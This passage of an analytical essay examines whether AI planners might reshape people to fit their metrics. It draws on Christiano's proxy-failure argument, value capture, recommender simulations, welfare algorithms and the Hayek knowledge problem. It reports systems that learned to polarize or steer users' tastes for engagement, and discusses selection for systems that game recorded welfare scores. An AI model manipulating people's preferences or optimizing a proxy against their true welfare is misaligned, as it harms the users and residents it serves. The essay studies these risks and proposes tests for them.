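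But a capable system might break that dependence. People get used to many losses. After the city moved Ana to a flat, she might rate her life 5 in the first year and 6 in the third, and still say she would rather have stayed. A system that talked with residents every day could also teach them to expect less, which would raise their ratings however their lives went. Some of the people it affects, such as infants and people not yet born, can't answer a survey.

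Using several measures at once makes these tricks harder, since persuading people to be content with less wouldn't raise their incomes. But the proof holds for 31 measured features as well as for one, as long as the system can adjust the unmeasured features separately. Someone also has to decide how much weight each of the 31 indicators gets before a system can maximize them, and a wrong weight can do as much damage as leaving an indicator out.

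### Christiano's warning and Dantzig's vinegar

Christiano (2019) applied similar reasoning to society as a whole in *What failure looks like*. He thought a slow catastrophe, in which people pursued easily measured goals at the expense of more important ones that were harder to measure, was more likely than one caused by the powerful, malicious systems that much of the discussion of AI risk focused on at the time. Machine learning improves by trial and error, which works best when results are quick and clear. For example, a company can test thousands of ways to get people to click on a link, but not to help them lead good lives.

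Christiano developed the argument in an exchange with another researcher, Richard Ngo, in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*. He held that organizations with measurable goals tend to outcompete the others and gain control of more resources. Ngo replied that competition often hurts organizations that pursue a bad measure, since a firm that chases revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. He thought the worry was stronger where success depends on someone who looks only at the figures, such as a politician. Even then, he doubted that politicians feel much pressure, since they ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP. The worry would apply more strongly to a city's welfare system, because it would answer to officials who read its figures and no competitor could drive it out of business.

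Another objection is that people have had powerful optimizers since the late 1940s, and have mostly noticed the absurd answers, ignored them and kept the useful ones. They have also kept caring about love and justice, even though a computer couldn't calculate them. George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimization problems, in the late 1940s. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife he would eat whatever the computer chose. Its first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

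But Dantzig's computer could only recommend the vinegar. A system with authority over housing and benefits would carry out its plan, and the people who suffered from the plan could not switch the system off. Its mistakes might also be harder to spot. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is wrong, but a gradual rise in loneliness has many possible causes. Christiano's argument also concerns a future in which AI runs most of the economy, and nothing in the history of computing resembles that. The precedent is much less reassuring about slow failures, like the one that took German foresters a century to correct, than about failures that are quick and obvious to the person in charge.

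### A system that understands values but answers to a score

Current language models can explain in detail why someone might miss a garden, so ignorance of human values may no longer be the main problem. The important question is whether the system would base its decisions on that understanding.

In the same exchange, Ngo argued that developers would teach systems to reason well on short tasks and then give them longer ones. He expected such systems to pick up subtle aims from spoken instructions, as a person does in a new job, and to have no strong bias towards whatever was easy to measure. Christiano answered that learning a concept is different from being motivated by it. Developers choose between systems by looking at results they can check, so a system's training might carry over from short tasks to long ones but not from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones. People now routinely give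 language models subtle aims in plain words, which supports part of Ngo's view but doesn't settle whether the models are motivated by those aims.

Suppose the motivation is good as well. An agency tries two versions of a welfare system that both perfectly understand what residents value. The first raises recorded welfare by 5 points and true welfare by 1, while the second raises recorded welfare by 3 and true welfare by 4. If the agency sees only the records, it will keep the first. If it chooses this way every year, it will select for systems that use their understanding of people to improve the records.

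A powerful planner would tend to find policies that the score overrates even if the score included this understanding, for example through a model that predicts how residents would judge each policy after living with it. That prediction would cover far more than income does, but it would still be a proxy. Neth notes that when researchers trained AI systems against a simplified model of what people want, they saw true performance rise and then fall in this way.

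Marklund and colleagues think the problem extends to any fixed score based on outcomes, including one that developers derive from human ratings or from a written constitution of principles. They calculate that making such a score safe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their main proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They expect the amount to remain impractical if outcomes fall into groups of equal value. Neither assumption fits a language model very well. A model trained on millions of accounts of what people regret losing can make a good guess about a loss that those accounts don't mention. The result is therefore more worrying for a city that maximizes a short list of indicators than for one whose system can make such guesses.

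### When people adopt the measure

All these models treat people's values as fixed. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how a measure can change them. Value capture happens when people whose own values are rich or still developing adopt a simplified version from outside and let it dominate their decisions. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a European holiday with two friends who wore fitness trackers. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals.

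The same thing can happen to institutions. Before a magazine began to rank American law schools, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, since some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities. Nguyen cites a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that most applicants came to care about the ranking itself. Most schools dropped their distinctive missions to avoid falling in the ranking. Governments also came to care deeply about their position on the United Nations' Human Development Index, though no concrete reward depended on it and the index's creators had called it a gross oversimplification. 99% Invisible's *The Score* reports that Nguyen once chased journal rankings until he was so bored with his own work that he nearly left philosophy.

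Nguyen connects value capture to Scott's account of legibility. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller where the soil was good, and only someone who knew the area could say how big it was. Distant officials needed acres, which are the same everywhere. Institutions choose measures of value for similar reasons, and people who adopt such a measure as their own goal become much easier for the institution to understand and compare. A welfare system that encouraged this to make people easier to measure would be seeking legibility, even if it never forced anyone to move.

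Value capture would also hide the damage. If the swimmer whom the fitness system persuaded to walk came to care mainly about step counts, their values would have narrowed to match the proxy. They would report being satisfied in a survey and would no longer complain about losing their friends at the pool.

Many people buy a tracker because they want the motivation, and it does get them walking. Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always bad, or that people should invent their values without help. He objects that a standard measure can't adapt to the person who adopts it, even if that person, like the walker, now has what they want. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the official grades of difficulty, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to move with as much control as he could, and he came home feeling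 restored. His misery was evidence that the first goal didn't suit him, and he could act on it because he was still willing to change the goal.

Nguyen contrasts this with people who stay in control of how they use a measure. They might count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel better, and stop counting if they don't. A city could review its welfare score in the same way, but it would need to hear from residents who had not learned to judge their lives by the score.

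## What AI systems have done so far

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known claim that AI systems already make people more predictable. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that social media algorithms built to maximize clicks learn to change what users want, because users with predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. He thought people with extreme political views were especially predictable, and so partly blamed these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism. If he is right, something close to legibility-seeking already affects a large share of humanity, though these algorithms optimize clicks rather than welfare.

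An algorithm could plausibly gain clicks by making people's tastes more predictable, but the effect might be too weak to matter. Changing someone's tastes is slow and uncertain, while showing people more of what they already like increases clicks right away. Clicks are also noisy, so an algorithm might never detect the small extra gain from predictability.

### Simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which the incentive Russell described was sure to exist. Each user's taste and each item of content were represented as directions on a circle, and the closer the two directions, the more engagement the item produced. All users began with tastes near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender offered a mix of items, the user picked one, and the user's taste then tended to drift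 towards whatever the feed made most rewarding. How randomly users picked depended on their tastes, and those with tastes near 270 degrees most consistently picked items that suited them.

A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove users' tastes strongly towards the single region where they were most consistent. A short-term recommender, trained to maximize only the engagement from its next offer, had a similar but much smaller effect. When the feed was random, users' tastes drifted the other way, towards a second, weaker region of consistency near 80 degrees.

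| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by users' original tastes | Judged by tastes formed on a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The last two columns score the same choices by tastes the users no longer had. The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but a score near zero means that at the start, the users would have been indifferent to what they ended up choosing.

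To discourage such shifts, Carroll and colleagues penalized the recommender for moving users away from their original tastes or from the tastes they would have formed on a random feed. They did this by adding the last two columns to its reward with equal weight. The shifts became much smaller. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, though they call the loss slight.

This kind of penalty is attractive for a welfare system because designers don't need to list everything people might lose. It would also work against value capture, since it evaluates the outcome partly by what people cared about before the system influenced them. But it would also penalize welcome changes, such as a new love of opera, and it requires a good estimate of how people would have changed without the system. In the simulation, a model trained on 7,500 users' past choices estimated this fairly well, though real people's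 tastes are more complicated than the simulated ones, which were directions on a circle.

The recommender in the experiment steered users' tastes, but this is a doubtful case of legibility-seeking because it already received running estimates of each user's tastes. It gained from the steering mainly because users with tastes near 270 degrees picked items that suited them better, and more information about the users would not have removed that gain.

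A second simulation has the same ambiguity. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained a recommender of political news on five simulated users. At each of 30 steps, the recommender offered a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article and earned a point if the user clicked. The most left-wing user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule simplified the results of experiments on real social media users, in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarization.

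The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It identified which side a user was on, then showed them articles from the other side, even though few users clicked on these, and finally showed the now more partisan user articles from their own side. It used the same strategy on new partisan users. For the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize, it showed articles that matched the user's tastes.

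The recommender gained surprisingly few extra clicks by polarizing people. A crude rule that recommended articles at random for ten steps, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number. Yet the recommender learned the manipulative strategy each time the researchers retrained it. This is some evidence that small gains from steering people can matter, although a simulation with five users has far less noise than a real platform.

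Kasirzadeh and Evans count a recommender as exploiting its users only if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. A test for legibility-seeking has to use a different comparison, with a world where the system can still influence people but already understands them.

A recommender that could predict every click would earn a point whenever the user would click on at least one of the three articles. If a user's interest in one article doesn't depend on their interest in another, this would happen with the left-wing user about 51 per cent of the time at the start and about 80 per cent once the user was fully polarized. Such a recommender could therefore still gain by polarizing users, because they would click more often. Evidence for Russell's claim would have to come from users who click no more than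 before but whose clicks are easier to predict.

### Real users

Both simulations gave the recommender an opportunity to benefit from changing people, so neither can show how often such opportunities arise on real platforms. Facebook and YouTube have both used reinforcement learning in their recommenders, but Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

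Field experiments since then have mostly measured political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not measurably change.

Later experiments on X found some effects on political attitudes. In one, published in *Science* in 2025, researchers reordered the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign to show more or less partisan hostility. This changed how warmly participants felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In another, published in *Nature* in 2026, economists assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed shifted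 some opinions in a conservative direction, but switching to the chronological feed did not shift them back, apparently because people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

So feeds can change people, and at least one change outlasted the feed that caused it. But these experiments did not test whether users became easier to predict, or whether the algorithm promoted certain content because it made them so. The 2025 experiment could not have tested the latter, because the researchers chose the new order themselves.

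A platform could test Russell's claim more directly by assigning some users to a long-term recommender and others to a short-term one. It could periodically show both groups the same unselected content and measure how well a fixed model predicts their choices. If people on the long-term recommender became more predictable, that would support the first half of the claim. To support the second half, the platform would also have to show that the recommender stopped changing people when it had better information about them.

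### Rewarding steady demand

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) describes an energy-pricing experiment in which engineers deliberately rewarded a controller for keeping people's behaviour steady. They used a simulated office building, with no real office workers, to prepare for a trial in a real building.

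Each simulated day, the controller received the utility's hourly prices and set its own prices for the workers, who moved their electricity use to cheaper hours. Its main reward depended on the building's energy bill. The researchers added a smaller reward based on SMiRL, the method that taught game-playing agents to seek familiar situations. The controller tracked the average demand for each hour of the day and how much that demand varied, and it lost reward when demand was far from that hour's average or varied widely.

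With this added reward for steadiness, the controller learned its best pricing strategy in about 50,000 simulated days (roughly 137 years) instead of 110,000 (300 years). A real building would need a controller that learns much faster. Both versions ended up with equally low energy bills, but demand was steadier with the added reward. The reward helped at a weight of 0.12, made no noticeable difference at 0.01, and at 0.25 or more made the controller perform worse than it did without the reward.

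The workers used a lot of electricity just before the peak-price hours. This was cheap for the building, but if many buildings did the same, demand on the grid would surge at new times. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged the problem and attributed it to a cost that their simulation left out. The steadiness reward contributed to the problem, but so did the lower bill from moving electricity use out of the expensive hours. The controller's reward also did not include any inconvenience to the workers.

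The engineers rewarded this controller directly for steady demand, so it did not learn on its own that predictable people were useful. They chose this reward partly because they hoped steadier demand would make the workers easier to learn about. Their reason fits the definition of legibility-seeking better than anything the recommenders did, but it was the engineers' reason, not the controller's. Other systems might come to standardize people in the same way. A team could add a small bonus for predictable behaviour to speed up training, and the finished system might keep people predictable even when this no longer helped anyone.

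### Planners told to raise welfare

A few experiments have explicitly given AI planners the goal of making people's lives go well, which recommenders and energy controllers don't have. In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a planner to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Its inhabitants gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money, and some could earn more from building than others. The planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year, and the revenue was shared equally among the inhabitants.

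The researchers tried two measures of welfare. One averaged everyone's utility, with more weight on people with low incomes, and the other multiplied equality by productivity. They compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a version of the American federal tax schedule, and a schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which derives tax rates from how strongly people's incomes respond to them. With four inhabitants, the planner beat the Saez schedule by 8 per cent on the first measure and 12 per cent on the second. With ten inhabitants, it led by 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent respectively.

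Part of the planner's advantage came from effects that the Saez formula leaves out. When taxes on the most skilled builder rose, that builder bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less even though their own tax rates had not changed. High earners also learned to lower their taxes by moving income from one year to another so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained networks with a small language model, which played both the planner and 100 workers. The workers had different jobs and opinions about tax, and their skills were based on American census data. Each worker's utility depended on income, hours worked and, in one version, whether they were satisfied with the tax policy. The planner tried new tax rates, observed the effect on welfare, and kept a record of its best results.

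In the version with satisfaction, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93 per cent over the American schedule. A tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent, and one also outperformed the planner in a simpler version with three tax brackets. But the researchers found both Saez schedules by starting from the planner's solution, so the two methods were not independent. The percentages are also a poor guide to the effects of real taxes, because neither simulated economy closely resembles a real one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that the successes of such methods depend on accurate simulators.

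Neither experiment could show legibility-seeking. The planner in the 2021 experiment would have benefited from more legible people, because it couldn't see their skills. A government that knew what each person was capable of earning could tax that ability directly, and nobody could reduce their tax by working less. But the planner could only change tax rates, and couldn't test people's skills or buy better data. Taxes changed how people worked, but even if this had made incomes a better guide to skill, the experiment could not have shown that the planner chose its taxes for that reason.

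The planner in the later experiment had even less reason to seek legibility, since it saw how utility was distributed among the workers. Its score also included everything the simulation counted as their welfare, so the workers had nothing of value, such as a garden or a friendship, that the score left out.

In the benchmark from Shi and colleagues, language models allocated jobs to smaller models but could not steer them. To save computation, the researchers had worked out in advance how each recipient would do on every task, so no allocation could change a recipient's abilities. The benchmark does show how poorly the language models of 2025 learned about the recipients they served. Fifteen of the 20 models scored lower than an allocator that assigned jobs at random, and a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best returns beat all 20.

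One reason was that many models relied too heavily on official records. Each allocator began with a public rating of every recipient's ability. The models that ranked highest as general chatbots tended to keep following these ratings even when recipients' results contradicted them. The allocators could see only the three most recent rounds, which may have made them rely more on the ratings. Still, a planner that gives more weight to records than to results could harm people without changing them to fit the records.

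The fairness of the models' allocations was also easy to change. When the best-scoring model was told to explain each choice in a single sentence, its allocations became much less equal, and its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised their fairness scores by an average of 0.08 but reduced efficiency somewhat. A city that used such a model could therefore unintentionally change whom it favoured by rewording its instructions.

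### Algorithms in welfare offices

Algorithms already influence decisions about people's benefits. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* uses audits, court records and budget documents to trace how six American state and county systems changed. It examines whether they came to work mainly as support or as control, with particular attention to who is harmed when a system makes a mistake.

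Michigan's MiDAS system looked for fraud in unemployment claims. Starting in 2013, it automatically accused about 40,000 people, many of them falsely, and its mistakes harmed the people it accused. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. If the model is wrong, the county may spend money on someone who would have stayed housed anyway, but nobody loses a benefit because of it.

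The study attributes this difference more to the institution's design than to the model. Los Angeles County, Washington State's programme for young people leaving foster care, and a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania all use predictive risk scores, but they differ in how far they support or control people. Michigan and New York used quite different technology, yet both built systems that penalized claimants.

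It also finds that budget politics favours control, because officials can count the money saved and the violations detected more easily than the crises prevented. New York's labour department publicized more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure for state auditors. Governments can avoid this bias. Los Angeles County worked with a research laboratory to measure the benefits of its help, and Washington linked its programme to a target for reducing homelessness.

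Some of these systems push people to fit their procedures. New York prioritised self-service and made it hard for claimants to reach staff, so people with unusual cases had to fit them into the available options. In Illinois, an algorithm assigns a health plan to people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, if they don't choose one. The state treats their silence as consent, and they can't freely change plans after 90 days.

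None of this shows that people changed their jobs, households or habits to suit the data, or that the agencies wanted claimants to be easier to measure. The study did not measure changes in people's behavior. New York might have preferred self-service only because it required fewer staff, and that reason would apply even if New York knew everything about every claimant. False accusations do give people a reason to keep their affairs simple and their records tidy, but if people did so, it would probably be a side effect of the search for fraud.

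The evidence is also limited because a single researcher coded all six cases, chose them for what each could reveal about the theory, and found more records where a system had caused a public dispute. Even so, the comparison suggests that in today's welfare offices, pressure on claimants is more likely to come from the agency than from the software. The software mostly makes predictions, and officials decide how to use them. An AI planner that controlled budgets and benefits would make more of those decisions itself. If the agency judged the planner by money saved, the planner could adopt the agency's bias.

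### A more direct test

An experiment could show legibility-seeking only if it let a planner choose between learning about people and changing them. A simulation of the home-help service described earlier could offer that choice. The planner could buy sensors, improve its model, or standardize residents by moving them into identical flats. Moving them would again do harm that the planner's score left out.

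As before, the loss is 4 per resident without any information. Standardizing cuts it to a quarter, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 and an unscored harm of 4. Suppose that sensors and a better model each also cut the loss to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, whether or not the planner has standardized the residents. The planner's best choice depends on what these two tools cost.

| Cost of each tool | Choice with the best score | Scored loss | True loss | Best choice for residents | True loss |
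|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Buy both tools | 0.45 | 0.45 | Buy both tools | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | Buy one tool and standardize | 1.35 | 5.35 | Buy both tools | 1.45 |
| 1 | Standardize only | 1.5 | 5.5 | Buy one tool | 2 |

When the tools cost little, the planner that maximizes its score also does what is best for residents, but when each tool costs 0.6, it both learns and steers. Evidence that a planner is investing in better data would therefore not rule out steering.

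If a trained planner standardized residents, the experimenters would need to find out why. They could retrain it in a version of the town where it knew everyone's needs from the start. A planner that had been seeking legibility should then stop standardizing residents. They could also offer a second reform that cost the same and moved just as many people, but left their needs as varied as before. A planner that chose this reform would have some other motive, or would have learned badly.

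Because the town is so simple, the experimenters can also calculate the best policy exactly. Rawat finds that where exact methods are feasible, they generally match or beat reinforcement learning, which can settle on a poor policy without warning. If the planner standardized people in the first row of the table, where doing so doesn't raise the score, the experimenters would know that the training had gone wrong.

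The table already shows what a planner that only maximizes its score would do. It would be more interesting to test a language model. Experimenters could give it the same choices in ordinary prose, along with letters from residents about their gardens and neighbours. They would tell it to maximize the score in some runs and to make residents as well off as possible in others. They should also disguise the story, perhaps by replacing the flats with school timetables or market stalls, because a model trained on accounts of Tanzania's villages might avoid the famous mistake but repeat it in an unfamiliar setting.

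The model could also pay a small fee to ask residents what they would lose from the change. As in the earlier example, a planner that cared only about its score would never pay. A model that asked, and left people alone when they described a serious loss, would be acting on something the score left out. The experimenters could then train it for many more rounds to raise its score and see whether it kept asking. If it did, the premise that the system will destroy what its score omits would look much weaker for language models. Stopping would support Christiano's worry that training on results people can check may not preserve concern for what they can't check.

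Such a test could show how a planner's actions change with the difficulty of getting information, but not which row of the table describes a real city. That depends on how easily an AI system can learn what earlier planners could not.

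## Whether AI can gather the knowledge that planners lacked

Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether a central planner could know enough to run an economy. Computers have largely removed one obstacle to planning, the amount of calculation required. It is less clear that AI removes the other, which is that many of the facts a planner needs never reach the centre.

### The calculation debate

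The debate began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that if a state owned every mine, mill and railway, no meaningful prices for them could form. People would still buy bread and shoes, so those goods would have prices, but nobody would buy or sell the mines and machines. A planner who could make shoes with more labour and less machinery, or the reverse, could not tell which method was more wasteful.

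In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would raise a price when a good ran short and lower it when stocks piled up, until supply matched demand. Lange later thought a computer could replace this trial and error by solving the equations in less than a second.

The equations are easy to solve once someone has filled them in. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, each tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel, and people want 80 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal for other uses. If s and c are the total amounts to produce, then

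s = 0.2c + 80 and c = 0.5s + 50,

and the answer is 100 tonnes of each. A whole economy needs a great many such equations. But Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, solved a system of 2,600 in less than a hundredth of a second, though each industry in it drew on only one or two others. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, maintains that even its opponents now accept that computation is not the problem.

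Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, asked where numbers like the 0.2, the 80 and the 50 would come from. The knowledge problem, as Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, is that such facts are scattered among millions of people and can never be "given" to a single mind. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with facts about a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. These facts are valuable for a short time to the person who knows them, and few people would think to report them to a ministry.

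Prices let people use such knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on other continents start to use less. They don't need to know why the price rose.

Hayek also explained why statistics could not replace prices. A statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Scott's complaint about standardization is similar, except that his planner removes the differences between farms that Hayek's statistician only ignores, which makes the statistics more reliable.

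Mises's objection differs from Hayek's. Salerno, in *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*, insists that Mises thought a planned economy was literally impossible, not just less efficient for lack of dispersed knowledge. A city's welfare system would avoid most of Mises's objection, because it would work inside a market economy and could look up the rent of a flat or the wage of a carer. Hayek's objection still applies, because prices help with only part of it. There is no market price for what Ana's garden means to her, or for the help of neighbours who mind her children for free.

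Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, makes a similar point about companies that write software. The facts that bear on ethical decisions are as scattered as any others, but nothing like a price system gathers them. The people who know these facts may not see why they matter. A programmer might know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but think of this as a technical detail rather than a privacy issue. A transport official might know that the last bus leaves an estate at six, but never think of the people who visit an elderly parent there after work. A welfare planner who overlooked such facts would be making a mistake that markets often make too.

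### Learning what people can't explain

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) set out the economic case that AI can gather knowledge that planners lacked. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive that a certain customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now find this in its sales records. Software can also read old paper archives, learn skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns, for example in fraud, that no person could have listed. Once a database or a trained model contains the knowledge, copying it costs almost nothing.

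The hardest part of this case concerns tacit knowledge, which experts can't put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to recover it from what experts do. They used a collection of online maths lessons with young children, each ending in a pupil's mistake. Expert teachers had written down how they would have replied. Earlier researchers had also interviewed experts and turned their explanations into a three-step guide.

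Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model, examples of the lessons and replies and had it work out the steps the experts were following. They then gave different guides to people who had never tutored maths, with about 90 people in each group. The model's guide brought these novices closer to the experts' standard than the guide based on the experts' own explanations did. So the model found at least part of what the experts had been doing but hadn't managed to describe. This was mainly how to talk to the child. Some versions of the guide had to have exactly three steps, like the experts' own, but the method worked best with a flexible format, which Cho and colleagues count among the conditions for success.

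This is good evidence that some tacit knowledge can reach a central system, but the task suited the method because everything the experts did was already in writing. The equivalent data for Scott's harbour pilot would be recordings of many passages through the same harbour, including the wind, the depth and every turn of the wheel. The scores also measured how useful, caring and human the replies sounded, not whether any child learned more.

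Even those recordings might not be enough, because people know more than they can tell, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) compares two explanations for this. The first is that there is too much to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins thought this was true of cycling, since physics can explain how a bicycle stays up but no rider can do the calculations in time. If the first explanation is right, better recording and faster computers should eventually solve the problem. The paper argues instead that some skills can't be written down, however much room there is. That would defeat a planner who governed by rulebook, but not necessarily one that used a neural network, which can pick up a skill without anyone writing out the rules.

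Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can already have tacit knowledge, in the technical sense of rules that guide their behaviour without being stated anywhere inside them. In one experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower, consistent with the new location. But the location of the Eiffel Tower is public knowledge, whatever form a network stores it in. The harbour pilot's knowledge is local as well as tacit, and a model can learn about a sandbar only from data about its harbour.

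Some AI developers agree with Hayek. In 2026 the company Thinking Machines cited him when it argued that a centralized intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner, because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The economist Donald Boudreaux (writing as DBx, 2026) quoted the company and added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could. The comparison is too dismissive, because AI, unlike an abacus, can learn from watching a teacher. Cho's result weakens the company's argument about tacit knowledge. It doesn't address fleeting or private knowledge, since the teachers' methods stayed the same between lessons and the teachers had agreed to share them.

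### When headquarters should take over

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn their argument into a model of a firm with a headquarters and N local managers, each running one asset, such as a café. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort, so how hard a manager tries depends on what they expect to gain. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to learn, because they would still earn something if they fell out with headquarters, while those who don't would be left with nothing.

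In return, headquarters can offer to coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which this coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. Let α be the manager's local autonomy, the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could still earn without headquarters.

With two managers, the part of each manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. (The fractions come from averaging over every order in which the three parties could join the business.) Multiplying both by six shows that central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

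λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive.

That result assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, the firm does better when the managers own the cafés, much as Hayek would have predicted. A café is worth nothing to headquarters without the knowledge of how to run it. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the cafés and the knowledge, and the condition above applies again.

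Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it owns. Suppose it can process only K of the N cafés, and that all the managers are alike. Central ownership then wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The table gives the value that λ has to exceed in a firm with 100 cafés.

| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | No local autonomy (α = 0) | Some (α = 0.3) | A great deal (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
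| 10 | 10 | 13.1 | 19.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

With α at 0.3, a headquarters that can handle ten cafés needs coordination to make effort about thirteen times as valuable, while one that can handle all 100 needs it to make effort only about 31 per cent more valuable. Processing power matters a great deal in this model, and AI has increased it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, while language models could take in more than a thousand pages at once by 2025.

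The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might still be better when λ doesn't meet it. Part of the steep fall in the table also comes from the model comparing only two alternatives, a headquarters that owns every café and one that owns none. When K is 10, the central firm owns 90 cafés that it can't handle, and their managers have little reason to make an effort. A real firm could take over ten and leave the rest alone.

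A larger limitation is that the model assumes AI makes local knowledge transferable, which a critic of planning would deny. Its results therefore can't show that AI does this. The model also measures success by a firm's total surplus, but a city's residents are not its managers, and a garden would count towards the surplus only if someone earned money from it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. Some decisions depend on things a person senses on the spot, such as worry in a client's voice. Systems trained on past data do worst on rare cases, and unusual tastes are hard to predict. A Mars rover has to act alone because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Privacy laws can stop a company from pooling data, and people may want a human judge even if software would reach the same verdict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the gaps in AI's knowledge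 to shrink, which leaves law and the preference for human judgment as the more lasting limits.

### What happened to the shop manager

Retailers tried central control by computer long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, built a system that forecast how many customers each shop would have. It told managers when to mix dough and bake, which cookies to promote, whether to call in more staff, and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company.

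The company probably wasn't seeking legibility. It wanted consistent cookies and efficient staffing, and would have wanted them however much it knew about its shops. But the case counts against the hope that a well-informed centre will leave people alone, because the company used its forecasts to take over the managers' decisions when it could have offered them as advice.

Such a system may also reduce the supply of knowledge it depends on. Cho and colleagues could recover the teachers' methods only because the teachers were still deciding for themselves how to reply. When a shop manager carries out the software's plan, the record shows only that plan, so a later model trained on it would learn nothing of what an experienced manager might have noticed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization can also reduce people's incentive to acquire skills.

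Central control can accommodate local differences, as it did at Walmart. From 1987 a satellite network gave the company's headquarters up-to-the-minute sales figures for every store. Central staff used these figures to decide which goods each store should stock and in what quantities, so they could send different goods to different stores. Store managers lost the decision here too, but customers didn't have to become more alike. A welfare system with good data might similarly tailor its help to each household while giving the household very little say.

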